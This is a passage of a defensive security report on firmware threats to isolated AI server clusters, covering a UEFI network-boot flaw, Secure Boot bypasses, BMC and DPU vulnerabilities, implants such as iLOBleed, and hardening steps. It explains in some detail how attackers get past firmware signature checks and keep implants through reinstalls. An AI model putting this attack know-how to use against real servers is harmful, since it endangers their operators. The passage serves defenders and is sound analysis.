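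The attacker's code runs once and doesn't persist, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), so it is not an implant. But it can open the way for other code that runs at every start. Whether that code could get into UEFI's own flash depends partly on the write protection that the server maker has set by the time network boot begins. It could more easily alter the operating system that the server is about to install. The reinstall itself would then deliver the malware, and comparing the flash chip with a reference image afterwards would find nothing wrong.

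In an isolated cluster, the attack would have to come from an implant elsewhere on the internal network, for example in a server, a BMC or a DPU that can reach the provisioning network. If all the servers run the same firmware release, the attacker needs to understand only one build. Reinstalling the whole cluster after a suspected compromise puts every server through the vulnerable step while an implanted device may still be on the network.

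The flaw's history suggests that this code gets little review. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008, though early reports called the flaw 16 years old, counting from November 2010, when the code spread to IPv6. Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it separately in early September with an unreleased research model that worked from the source code alone. The model also wrote a fix, which the company's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers. According to The Hacker News, the EDK II package containing the driver has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

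In January 2024, Quarkslab had already published PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in the same package's IPv6 code, after what it called a cursory inspection. Most of them, much like the new flaw, came from trusting a length supplied by the other computer. Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, released fixes for two of the nine in November 2025 but then withdrew them because they broke network boot (Ubuntu, *edk2 regression*, 2025).

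Google and Anthropic had planned to announce the 2026 flaw in January 2027, to give manufacturers time to prepare. But in September, AMI, one of the main suppliers of UEFI firmware, published a proposed fix that described the flaw, and TianoCore followed with an advisory on October 22. Anyone could then study the fix while almost every server still lacked it.

TianoCore merged the fix on October 15, 2026 and included it in its November release. By early December, Hewlett Packard Enterprise had issued fixed firmware for its ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12 servers and several other lines, with builds dated November 11 to 13. Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, and for many older boards only on request. AMD was referring customers to their hardware makers. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), the source for these details, also states that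 exploit code was publicly available but that nobody had reported a real attack. NVIDIA's August firmware guide for the B300 is older than the public fix, so B300 owners should assume that the August release is vulnerable unless NVIDIA says otherwise.

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. ThreatRoundup gives Anthropic's estimate for critical UEFI fixes as six to twelve months or more. Updating the UEFI package in a Linux distribution can mislead an operator who is checking for the fix, because it protects virtual machines but not the physical server underneath. The official advisory is also a poor guide to patch status, since it still read "Not patched currently" in late October, after the fix had gone into the public code.

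Until fixed firmware arrives, ThreatRoundup recommends turning off network boot on machines that start from a local disk, isolating the provisioning network, and filtering oversized error messages. Blocking all error messages would break other network functions. For a new isolated cluster, it is better to install fixed UEFI firmware through the BMC before the first network boot, if the maker has released it and the BMC is trustworthy. Otherwise, an operator can install from physical media, a small group of servers at a time, with nothing else connected to the network. This is slow for 1,000 machines, and the media need checking too.

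### Signed programs that get past secure boot

An attacker can get past secure boot without a flaw in the UEFI firmware by using an old program that has a valid signature and a dangerous function. A rollback similarly uses old firmware with a valid signature.

Two disclosures in June 2026 were of this kind. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists twelve programs that carry computer makers' signatures. Most are versions of the UEFI shell, a diagnostic tool that can change memory or stored settings directly. The design error was signing such a tool for general use without restricting those functions. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access can use one of these programs to run unsigned code before the operating system loads, provided the server trusts the certificate of the maker that signed the program.

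The vendor list in the notice marks only GIGABYTE as affected, but Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had made no statement. Supermicro said the problem did not apply to its products. The list marks AMD as not affected, although an AMD shell is among the twelve programs. AMD said that the product has reached the end of its security support.

The other disclosure affects more machines. Shim is a small boot loader that lets Linux start on machines that trust Microsoft's signature. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) reports that signed copies, mainly from version 0.9 and earlier, let attackers bypass Secure Boot. The security company ESET (2026) counted eleven vulnerable copies. Even if a machine has none of them installed, attackers can bring their own copy, provided the machine trusts Microsoft's certificate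 for third-party UEFI software. Many Linux servers trust that certificate because they need it to start with Secure Boot on.

CERT Coordination Center warns that code which runs this early can load malicious components that survive an operating system reinstall. They survive only if the reinstall leaves the start-up partition alone, or if the attacker used the early access to write to one of the other stores in the table. The signed program itself is a file, usually on a drive, and overwriting that drive removes it. A secure boot bypass is therefore better understood as a way to install an implant than as a place to store one.

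The remedy is a list of revoked signatures, called DBX, which each server keeps in its UEFI settings. Microsoft has revoked the vulnerable shims, but a revocation has no effect on a server until that server's list includes it. An isolated cluster receives no automatic updates, so someone has to bring in the new list and apply it to every server. Resetting the UEFI settings to factory defaults as a cleaning step can bring back the older list that the server shipped with.

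The operator of an isolated cluster can also limit what the servers trust by installing the cluster's own keys and removing the certificates of Microsoft and the server maker. Old programs that others signed would then no longer start. But the start-up code on some network cards and GPUs carries a Microsoft signature, so the operator has to approve that code separately or those cards may not work during boot. The change is worth testing on one server before a wider rollout.

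## Judging the baseboard management controller

Operators usually reinstall software, update firmware and take inventory through the BMC, so if they can't trust it, they have few other ways to clean or check the machine remotely. Researchers have found serious flaws in the BMCs of most large server makers, and attackers have exploited some of those flaws.

### What control of a BMC gives

Someone logged in to a BMC as administrator can do most of what a person standing at the server could do. They can control its power, screen and boot media, type on its keyboard, read its serial console and install firmware, all without an account on the operating system. While testing a BMC, NVIDIA's security team used the remote keyboard to change the boot loader's settings and got a command line on the host without a password. Secure boot was off on that server, but the team noted that an attacker could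 turn it off through the BMC unless a password protected the UEFI settings.

Some of these functions need little privilege. Moore found that in 19 of 22 product entries, the firmware lists the serial console as open to the lowest of IPMI's four account levels. Almost all products list power control and the choice of boot device as open to accounts one level below administrator. A particular machine may enforce stricter limits than its firmware lists.

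The BMC can also act on the host before any operating system runs. On Dell servers, it presents virtual disks to UEFI at each start, and the host runs maintenance programs from them. This is a documented feature, and anyone who took over the BMC would gain the same ability.

A BMC's access to the host's memory depends on the model. *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, by the security company Synacktiv, describes how iLO 4, an older Hewlett Packard Enterprise BMC, can read and write host memory directly. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover the encryption keys of NotPetya, a destructive malware, from a host it had locked. Another researcher showed similar access on Dell's iDRAC the same year. ASPEED's chips, which Supermicro and many other makers use, are harder to use this way. On the AST2500, Moore found that DMA reaches only the first 4 GB of host memory. On the newer AST2600,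 one method could write to any address but could not read. The IOMMU can block this access, but a BMC that can change UEFI settings may be able to turn the IOMMU off before the operating system starts.

In the other direction, from the host to the controller, an attacker needs root (full administrator rights) on the host's operating system. The table shows what works in each direction.

| Capability | Direction | What it requires |
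|---|---|---|
| Power, screen, keyboard, serial console, boot media | BMC to host | A BMC login |
| Changing UEFI settings or flash | BMC to host | A BMC login and a model that allows it |
| Reading and writing host memory | BMC to host | Control of the BMC. Shown on iLO 4 and Dell iDRAC, partly on ASPEED chips |
| Creating BMC accounts, changing passwords, loading BMC firmware | Host to BMC | Root on the host and an open command channel |
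| Full BMC administration with no password | Host to BMC | Root on the host, Hewlett Packard Enterprise only |
| Reading and writing the BMC's own memory | Host to BMC | Root on the host and an ASPEED chip with its bridges left on |

An attacker can combine the two directions to get around a reinstall. Someone who gets root on the host once can take over the BMC without knowing its password, leave code there while the operator reinstalls the server, and then use the BMC to get back into the clean system.

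### Flaws in AMI's firmware

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware from AMI and adapt it. In 2023, NVIDIA's team presented an analysis of AMI firmware in which it found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. The team had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device.

The most serious flaw let anyone who could reach the BMC over the network run their own code on it without logging in. While handling a login attempt, the firmware copied unchecked text into a fixed-size buffer. The firmware lacked the usual protections against this kind of attack, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses, and the team reported that the flaw was not difficult to exploit. Another flaw allowed anyone with BMC credentials to read and write the memory of the program that handles IPMI. The BMC also stored its encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt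 them.

The team also confirmed that an IPMI weakness from 2013 was still present. When someone tries to log in, the BMC sends back a hash made from the account's password before authenticating them. An attacker who knows a valid username can collect the hash and guess passwords offline without being locked out. The IPMI 2.0 standard requires this behavior, so manufacturers can't fix it and still comply. Needing a username gives little protection on the firmware NVIDIA tested. The BMC took slightly longer to reject a name whose first letters were right, and the team could work out valid names from the timing.

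AMI fixed the 18 flaws. NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability notices in parallel, since some of its products also use the firmware.

Eclypsium disclosed another AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. AMI's firmware let the host send Redfish requests to its own BMC without logging in. The BMC identified these requests by a web header that the sender fills in, so anyone who could reach its web interface could fake the header and become administrator. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists AMI's MegaRAC SP-X versions 12 before 12.7 and 13 before 13.5 as affected. Eclypsium warns in *A Historic First* that an attacker could alter firmware, damage hardware by raising its voltage, or trap servers in endless reboots.

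On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, and federal agencies had three weeks to address it. But attacks on BMCs had begun years earlier. Moore's history of the field includes an iLO flaw from 2017 that attackers exploited widely, and the JungleSec ransomware of 2018. The CISA entry shows that the flaw works outside a laboratory, but it doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, or show whether anyone left an implant behind.

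### An AI-assisted survey of 40 makers

Moore's August 2026 study covered far more products than any earlier one. It examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors between July 1 and August 2, relying heavily on AI models. Moore's team unpacked each firmware image, converted the machine code back into readable code, and had several models search it for flaws. The team then tried to disprove each lead and tested the surviving ones on emulated devices and, where possible, on real hardware.

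The models processed 38 billion tokens (the units of text they read and write), nearly all from rereading the same material. Half of the tokens went to measuring how common the flaws were, and only 6% to developing exploits. The team started with 620 leads and confirmed 123 findings, 9 of them critical and 14 high severity. It also wrote up 396 failed experiments.

Moore's team compared eight models on one part of iLO 4's firmware, tracking twelve possible issues. All eight models found six of them, but two appeared in only one model's results. Some models also overstated a problem or described a security check that wasn't there. These errors show why the checking mattered. An operator who asks a single model to review firmware should expect both missed issues and inaccurate claims.

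Most of the 123 findings require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, on three makers' firmware, give an attacker administrator rights without one. The study also covered power equipment and serial console servers, so not every finding concerns a BMC. Lantronix and Eaton, which make such devices, account for 20 of the findings. H3C and Dell had the most, with 12 each. The table gives the main published results for server products.

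| Product | Findings for that maker | Main results | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO 4 | 8 | Code execution before login, and recovery of the factory administrator password | Network access to the BMC |
| Supermicro, several generations | 9 | Login without a password | Network access to the BMC |
| Supermicro, several generations | Included above | Ordinary users can become administrators | A BMC account |
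| OpenBMC | 5 or fewer | Login using a built-in default key, and a way to switch an open session to another account | Network access to the BMC |
| Dell iDRAC | 12 | Commands that manage the pre-boot disks are listed as open to ordinary users | A BMC account |
| Huawei openUBMC | 9 | A default key gives administrator rights, and resetting the password doesn't remove it | Network access and the key, which ships with the product |

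OpenBMC matters more than its number of findings suggests, because Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C use versions of it in some products. Moore's company runZero disclosed critical login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code on September 15, 2026. The study also covered the BMC on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card.

The evidence is uneven. Moore's team tested on nine physical servers of five models from two makers, so many of the results for other products come from emulation or from reading code. Several promising leads also failed late, and Moore lists three that had reached a draft advisory before proving wrong or weaker than they seemed.

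Some of the project's results were already known. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes how the project found a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 that gives an attacker root on the BMC and that Lenovo's vulnerability record already covered. The finding is still useful to operators, because an old flaw is as dangerous as a new one on a server that nobody has updated.

Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview also found a flaw in U-Boot, a program that starts many small computers, including Supermicro BMCs. U-Boot's loader for EFI programs (the format that UEFI runs) did not check the size fields inside a program, so a malformed program could overwrite memory far outside its space. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89*, the maintainers released a fix in June 2026 and the details became public in August. The flaw affects a BMC only if its copy of U-Boot includes that loader and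 an attacker can get it to load a program. Many BMCs start Linux without using the loader.

BMC firmware is obscure, varies by maker and often comes without source code. Each product used to take a lot of work to study, which gave some protection that these projects weaken. Moore's project covered 40 vendors in a month, and a state that wanted to attack a particular cluster would need to study only a few firmware images.

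### What the exposure figures count

Reports of Moore's study often quote the share of BMCs that an attacker could easily take over, but there are two sets of figures. One comes from scans of about 125,000 devices on the public internet, and the other from a sample of about 130,000 on the private networks of runZero's customers.

| Measure | Public internet | Private networks |
|---|---|---|
| No credential needed, before the new findings | 2.0% | 8.3% |
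| No credential needed, with the new findings | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Easy to exploit, default and weak passwords included, before | 8% | 12% |
| Easy to exploit, default and weak passwords included, after | 21% | 30% |
| BMC gives out a password hash | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The first two rows are from Moore's slides for the Black Hat conference, and the next two are from the slides for DEF CON a few days later. The two sets treat passwords differently, which probably explains most of the gap between their starting figures. Neither set counts every device that gives out a password hash, although a weak password would make many of those easy to break into. All the figures are estimates of how many devices are vulnerable, not how many have been attacked.

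Of the internet devices that answered, 22% were decoys, fake devices that researchers set up to attract attackers. The scanner identified and skipped them, but Moore left them in the total. Without them, the share of internet devices that need no credential rises to about 29%, almost the same as on private networks.

Counts vary with the method. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands*, reports that researchers at Lava found more than 36,000 internet-facing BMCs with the 2013 IPMI weakness, while Moore's scan found 23,000 to 25,000. The private-network column is the relevant one for an isolated cluster, and almost half of the devices in it returned a password hash. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that some of the affected machines contained a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password.

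### Supermicro's signature check

An attacker who gets into a BMC may not be able to stay there, because installing altered firmware normally requires getting past the signature check on updates. Supermicro's check failed repeatedly between January 2025 and January 2026, each time because of a variation on the same design error.

Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* how the BMC checks an uploaded firmware image. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, then reads a table inside the uploaded image that lists the image's regions by position and size. It joins the signed regions end to end, calculates a single hash of the result, and uses the public key to confirm that Supermicro signed that hash.

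The signature proves that the bytes in the regions listed in the table, taken in order, are the ones Supermicro released. But when the BMC starts, it runs whatever is at certain fixed positions in its flash chip. The signature protects those positions only if the table lists them, and the table arrives in the same file as the code. An attacker can move all the genuine bytes elsewhere in the image, list their new location in the table, and put altered code where the BMC starts. The hash still matches because the BMC calculates it over the genuine code, which it will never run.

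The uploaded file determined which parts of itself the BMC would check, so a stronger signature algorithm or a longer key would not have helped. Either the list of regions has to be fixed in advance, or the BMC has to check that the signed content includes the table it reads and that every region is at the location the BMC will run it from.

| Flaw | Made public | Design error |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The BMC accepted whatever list of regions the image contained |
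| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The first fix limited what the list could contain, but the BMC still used the first list it found, so an attacker could add one |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | Newer boards had a separate version of the check with the original error |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The second fix fixed the list's position but removed the earlier limits on its contents |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The fix for the newer boards didn't make sure that the signature covered the whole list |

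NVIDIA's team found the first flaw, and the security firm Binarly found the other four. All five require administrator access to the BMC, which is why Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates the severity of CVE-2025-12007 at only 7.2 out of 10. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because anyone with root on the host can create a BMC administrator account if the server's command channel is open. Each flaw lets the attacker's code run every time the BMC starts.

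CVE-2025-6198 also bypassed a hardware protection. The board that Binarly tested, the X13SEM-F, has a root of trust that is supposed to stop altered firmware from starting, but at start-up the board checked only the boot loader and not the Linux kernel that the boot loader starts. Ivanov's team altered the kernel, passed the update check and got the board to run the altered kernel. A root of trust listed on a product sheet may therefore not cover every stage of start-up, so the operator has to ask which stages it covers.

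Supermicro released another round of fixes in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed them on two boards and concluded that they work. The BMC now checks that the table it reads is the one the signature covers, and restricts where the regions may be. As a side effect, it rejects older releases because their regions are in forbidden places, which prevents rollback on the two boards.

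Ivanov had two reservations. Supermicro still signs with the same key, so the older vulnerable images keep valid signatures, and only the position rules stop a BMC from accepting them. On the X13SEM-F, the new check also runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the separate protected environment the old one used, so an attacker with root on the BMC could bypass it. The fixed releases are 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F, and other boards have their own version numbers. A server whose last fix was installed in 2025 is still vulnerable.

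Moore then found a way to avoid the firmware check. Supermicro BMCs let an administrator save the BMC's settings to a file and restore them later. The file is unsigned, and the BMC calculates a checksum for it but ignores the result. A BMC administrator can use an altered file to plant code that runs as root whenever the BMC starts, and Moore confirmed this on about four generations of hardware. Resetting the BMC doesn't remove the code.

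This flaw has only medium severity, but it matters for checking servers because the firmware in flash remains exactly as Supermicro released it. A comparison that covers only the firmware regions would find nothing wrong. Comparing a BMC's flash chip with a reference image therefore has to include the settings area, which legitimately differs between machines.

### iLOBleed, an implant found in use

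In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz published its analysis of iLOBleed, the disk-erasing implant in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The company had investigated several incidents since 2020 and found that the attackers had disguised the implant as a module of the iLO 4 firmware, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*.

The implant faked successful updates, including the expected messages and log entries. SecurityWeek reported that it also took the version number from the new firmware and displayed it in the right places. An administrator who updated a group of servers and then checked their version numbers would have seen every update appear to succeed.

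Hewlett Packard Enterprise had redesigned the login page between versions 2.30 and 2.55, but an infected BMC reported 2.55 while still showing the old page. This mismatch revealed the implant, and Eclypsium described it as a very visible indicator. However, an attacker could easily correct it, and the check is no use on a product whose login page hasn't changed.

Nobody has established how the attackers got in, according to The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021). The BMC's network port is one possibility. An administrator or root user on the host could also install the implant. SecurityWeek quotes Amnpardaz as warning that infection is therefore possible even with the BMC's network cable unplugged, which may be the most important fact about the case for an isolated cluster.

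Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Amnpardaz disagreed about how much patching would help. According to a copy of its notice at BugZero, the manufacturer said the attack relied on a vulnerability it had fixed in 2017, advised iLO 4 owners to install that update, and said iLO 5 was not affected. An Amnpardaz researcher replied on the company's forum, in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), that the attacks had also affected fully patched servers, including some Gen10 servers, which have iLO 5. The researcher had found the persistent implant only on iLO 4. Both statements can be true if the attackers had another way in, such as root access on the host, but could make their code persist only on the older chip.

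The case is strong evidence that a BMC implant can survive reinstalls and updates in real use. It is weaker evidence about current AI servers, because iLO 4 is used in servers several generations old and lacks the hardware root of trust that its successors have. One well-documented case is also little evidence of how common such implants are. NSA and CISA warned in 2023 that antivirus software, intrusion detection and even TPM attestation are ineffective against a compromised BMC, so most owners have no tool that would find one.

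### What remains in an isolated cluster

Most BMC headlines are about attackers who find a login page on the internet, and isolating a cluster from the outside stops them. Moore describes three other places from which someone can attack a BMC, and all three exist inside an isolated cluster.

| Attacker's position | What it opens up | Status in an isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Every flaw that needs only network access | Removed |
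| The management network | Password hashes, CVE-2024-54085, the AMI login flaw, the login bypasses in Moore's study | Remains |
| Root on the host | The command channel and ASPEED bridges, and through them the Supermicro update flaws | Remains |
| Another component in the server | Malformed messages to the BMC over the internal management bus | Remains |

The host is the most likely starting point for an attack. An attacker might get root there through tampered software that the operator installs, through a malicious insider, or while the server was previously on another network. From the host, the attacker can get into the BMC without a password. If all the BMCs share one management network, the attacker can then reach the others by exploiting flaws that require only network access. Each compromised BMC gives the attacker control of another host. None of this traffic crosses the ordinary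 cluster network, so monitoring there would miss it.

The machine that runs the management software deserves as much protection as the BMCs. It usually stores a login for every server, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the BMCs.

Components inside the server are a less familiar danger. The BMC queries network cards, power supplies and GPU boards for their identity over a shared bus, and it accepts the replies without authentication. Moore found that some BMC code relied on lengths supplied by the other device, including during firmware updates, before any signature check. An implant in a network card or a counterfeit power supply might therefore be able to take over the BMC. Sealing the cluster would not stop such an attack, though Moore doesn't report one.

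The risk to an isolated cluster also grows over time. runZero is publishing technical details of its findings in stages, as disclosure deadlines expire. An operator who isolated a cluster in August 2026 will keep learning about flaws in BMCs already inside it, and so will anyone who wants to attack it.

### Settings that reduce the risk

CISA and the NSA published joint guidance on hardening BMCs in June 2023 (CISA, 2023), and Moore's talks end with a prioritized list of measures. Moore's list mostly matches the guidance but is stricter about access from the host, which network isolation does not block.

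To limit access from the host:

- Turn off the host's command channel to the BMC, if the maker provides a setting for it. Companies that rent out whole servers already do this. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts the channel to approved commands, but it is off by default, and Lenovo lets administrators lower the channel's privilege.
- Leave the drivers for that channel out of the operating system image. This is a weaker measure, because an attacker with root can load a driver again.
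- Ask the maker in writing whether the firmware turns off the ASPEED bridges. The owner usually can't change this, and Moore warns that host software may be able to reverse some of the chip's protections later.
- Turn on the IOMMU and secure boot, set a UEFI password and encrypt the disks, so that control of the BMC doesn't lead as directly to control of the host.

Turning off the command channel on a DGX B300 would stop an administrator from changing the BMC's address from the operating system, and it may interfere with tools that install firmware from the host. The operator would have to do both over the management network. It makes sense to close the channel after the initial setup, and to check on one server that updates still work.

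To limit movement over the management network:

- Use the BMC's dedicated port, and turn off the shared one. Kerner reports that a BMC whose settings have been reset can pick up an address on whichever network its port is connected to, so a reset can undo this separation without any warning.
- Turn off IPMI and use only Redfish. Moore puts this first, because it removes the password-hash weakness and most of the login flaws. Redfish has flaws of its own, CVE-2024-54085 among them, so only the management machine should be able to reach it.
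- Give every BMC a different username and a different long random password. IPMI requires the BMC to store its passwords in recoverable form, and Supermicro encrypts them with a key that is the same in all its products. Reading one BMC's flash could otherwise open the whole cluster.
- Put each BMC on its own virtual network, so that it can talk to the management machine but not to other BMCs.

The last measure takes some planning. Each B300 server has three BMCs with network access, counting those on its DPUs, and standard Ethernet allows 4,094 virtual networks. Beyond about 1,300 such servers, the operator would need separate sets of virtual networks, or switches that can block traffic between neighboring ports. Port blocking is probably simpler at any size.

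According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the joint guidance also recommends checking for BMC updates every month or quarter, regularly collecting copies of the firmware to look for unexpected changes, and treating an unused BMC as if someone might connect it one day. It recommends placing sensitive workloads on hardware that can audit both BMC and UEFI firmware, and cautions that a server with a TPM doesn't necessarily collect measurements of its BMC.

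An implant already running on the BMC can ignore any setting stored there while reporting that the setting is on. On a server of unknown history, the operator should therefore clean the BMC before hardening it. Rules on the network switch are more reliable because the BMC can't change them. If the operator can take only one network measure, it should be a switch rule that prevents the BMCs from reaching each other, followed by a test from one BMC's port to confirm that the switch enforces it.

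## Judging network cards and DPUs

Switch rules can contain a compromised BMC, because its traffic has to pass through the switch. They do much less against a compromised network card, which also has direct access to the server's memory. A DGX B300 has eleven network devices of three kinds, which differ a lot as places to hide an implant.

### What each kind of card contains

An ordinary NIC, such as the B300's on-board Intel chip, moves packets between the cable and buffers in the server's memory.

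A ConnectX-8 card does the same job much faster and adds remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Training jobs use it to exchange data between GPUs in different servers. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that bypassing the operating system skips all of its security checks, and that RoCE v2, the usual form of RDMA on Ethernet, doesn't encrypt the data. A hostile card could therefore read or alter training data in transit unless the software above it adds protection.

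*Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) describes a BlueField-3 as a ConnectX-7 joined to an Arm processor with 32 GiB of memory. According to *TurboRetry* (2026), the card also has packet processors that can read and write the host's memory over PCIe with ordinary load and store instructions.

| | Ordinary NIC | ConnectX-8 | BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a B300 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
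| Processors | A few small ones | Several, of NVIDIA's own design | Those of a ConnectX-7, plus Arm cores, packet processors, a BMC and a root of trust |
| Permanent storage | Usually one flash chip | Usually one flash chip | Eight stores, including a 128 GB drive |
| Operating system | None in the usual sense | None in the usual sense | Linux on the Arm cores and on the BMC |
| Traffic it handles | Its own port | Its own port, including RDMA | Its own ports, with Linux able to inspect and redirect packets |

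To implant a ConnectX card, an attacker has to write code for an unusual processor with no public manual. A BlueField would run ordinary Linux malware compiled for Arm, and it has plenty of storage to hide the malware in. But the owner can log in to the BlueField's Linux system and inspect it, and has no comparable way to inspect a ConnectX.

Product names can be misleading. NVIDIA uses "SuperNIC" for ConnectX-8 cards and for some BlueField-3 cards, whose Arm processor ships inactive.

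### Research since 2008

Researchers worked out the main dangers of network card firmware more than fifteen years ago. In 2008 Arrigo Triulzi showed that altered network card firmware could work with code on a graphics card to provide a remote login hidden from the operating system. The two devices exchanged data directly over the server's internal connections.

In 2010 Guillaume Delugré reverse engineered the firmware of a common Broadcom card and replaced it with a rootkit (malware that hides itself). The card didn't require a signature, so the rootkit could persist in its stored firmware. The same year, Loïc Duflot and colleagues at the French government's security agency took control of a Broadcom card over the network by exploiting a flaw in its remote administration feature. They then used the card's DMA access to plant a backdoor in the host's memory. Their control of the card was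 temporary, and the attack worked only on certain models with the feature turned on.

Cards in AI servers check signatures that these older cards did not, and until recently few outsiders could read their firmware. Three Danish hackers spent about half a year working out the instruction set of iRISC, the custom processor inside NVIDIA's ConnectX cards, and built a module that lets Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool, read its code. BornHack's *Reverse engineering a high-end NIC* (2024) identifies their card as a 100-gigabit ConnectX-5, three generations older than the card in the B300.

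Rudloff, Svensson and Søholm (2024) published their tools without having found a vulnerability. In *ConnectX/iRISC research*, they told the Linux networking developers that they had no idea what flaws others might find with the tools, and asked NVIDIA for documentation. NVIDIA thanked them by name in its 2024 acknowledgments, without listing a vulnerability. Their work makes ConnectX firmware easier to attack, but it also makes independent inspection possible for the first time, provided that later cards use a similar processor.

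### The first DPU bootkit

A bootkit is malware that runs during start-up, before the operating system loads. Lyakhov and Michael presented the first known DPU bootkit in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 talk at the CanSecWest security conference. They bypassed UEFI Secure Boot on a BlueField-3, used the bypass to build the bootkit, and then launched a DMA attack from the card against the host.

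The card has two layers of start-up protection. The first is a secure boot chain that starts from code permanently fixed in the chip, which checks NVIDIA's public key against a hash burned into the chip. Operators should use the method NVIDIA provides to check whether each card supports this. The second is UEFI Secure Boot on the Arm side, which is supposed to detect altered boot loaders and operating system files, according to NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*.

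Lyakhov and Michael reported breaking the second layer. Their bootkit is therefore probably stored on the card's own drive or in the flash that holds its start-up software. It would run every time the card starts, even after the server is reimaged. Fully rewriting the card's storage should remove it, unless the attacker has also compromised the card's BMC or lower firmware.

The researchers' conference summary doesn't identify the design error behind the bypass, the access an attacker needs first, or whether the host's IOMMU was on during the DMA attack. As of late August, NVIDIA's 2026 acknowledgments listed neither researcher. This doesn't establish whether a fix exists, so operators should ask NVIDIA which BlueField release, if any, addresses the bypass.

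For recovery, the card's BMC can store a copy of the Arm side's software image and write it back, as NVIDIA describes in its troubleshooting guide. The operator has to clean the card's BMC first, for the same reason that the server's BMC is cleaned before UEFI. The image also has to come from a trusted source, because a copy taken from a compromised card may include the implant.

According to the same guide, a card with Secure Boot on fails to start if the Microsoft certificate is missing from its UEFI settings. An operator who removes that certificate from the servers to block old signed programs therefore can't simply do the same on the DPUs. As long as the card trusts the certificate, an Arm version of a vulnerable shim might start on it, so the DPUs need their own updates to the revocation list.

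### Flaws that let code run on a card

Attacks using several recent flaws start from a virtual function, a slice of a network card that the host can assign to a virtual machine as if it were a separate card. The table gives the published effect of each flaw.

| Flaw | Where the attacker starts | Design error | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23351, ConnectX and BlueField | A virtual function | The command interface writes outside its buffer when given malformed input | Code runs on the card |
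| CVE-2025-23299, ConnectX and BlueField | High privileges on the host | The management interface writes outside its buffer | Code runs on the target system |
| CVE-2026-65094, BlueField-3 | A virtual machine | The emulated network device lets an attacker choose what to write and where | Code runs on the affected system |
| CVE-2025-33242, ConnectX-8 microcontroller in B300 systems | The network, according to the bulletin | A debug mode can override hardware locks | Altered data or an outage |
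| CVE-2025-56547, Broadcom NetXtreme-E | A virtual machine | Not published | Possible escape to other virtual machines, or loss of network |
| CVE-2025-56548, Broadcom NetXtreme-E | A virtual machine | Not published | Less severe, scored 4.6 out of 10 |

As published, all six give temporary control or cause an outage. None of the descriptions mentions a lasting change to flash.

CVE-2025-23351 is the most worrying of the NVIDIA flaws because exploiting it requires so little access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.0 out of 10 and lists its publication date as July 1, 2026. According to Cyber Security News, NVIDIA's bulletin later that month included CVE-2026-65094, which has the same score. Both flaws matter most where several users share a server. In a cluster where one team runs every job directly on the hardware, an attacker is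 more likely to have root on the host already, though containers may also receive virtual functions.

An attacker needs high privileges to exploit CVE-2025-23299. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU120620 Out-of-bounds write in ConnectX Firmware and BlueField* (2025) rates it low risk, and Dell's *DSA-2026-121*, which covers PowerEdge servers, rates it medium. These ratings are probably too low for implants, because code on the card could survive a reinstall that removes the attacker from the host.

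The B300 flaw also has a low rating in Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026). Neither altered data nor an outage is an implant, but an operator should still ask NVIDIA which locks the debug mode could override, because hardware locks often prevent software from rewriting protected firmware.

Alexey Kovrizhnykh of Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found the two Broadcom flaws in firmware version 231.1.162.1, and Broadcom has released an update. The more serious flaw has a severity score of 8.2. An attacker needs only to run code in a virtual machine on the server, which a cloud customer can do.

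To turn any of these flaws into an implant, an attacker would have to get from the card's working memory to its flash. Code that controls the running firmware may be able to write to flash without passing the usual update check. If the card verifies its firmware at start-up, the altered code should fail to run, unless the attacker finds a second flaw in that verification or hides something in the settings, which signatures often don't cover. That worked on Supermicro's BMCs. Nobody has published such an attack chain for a ConnectX card.

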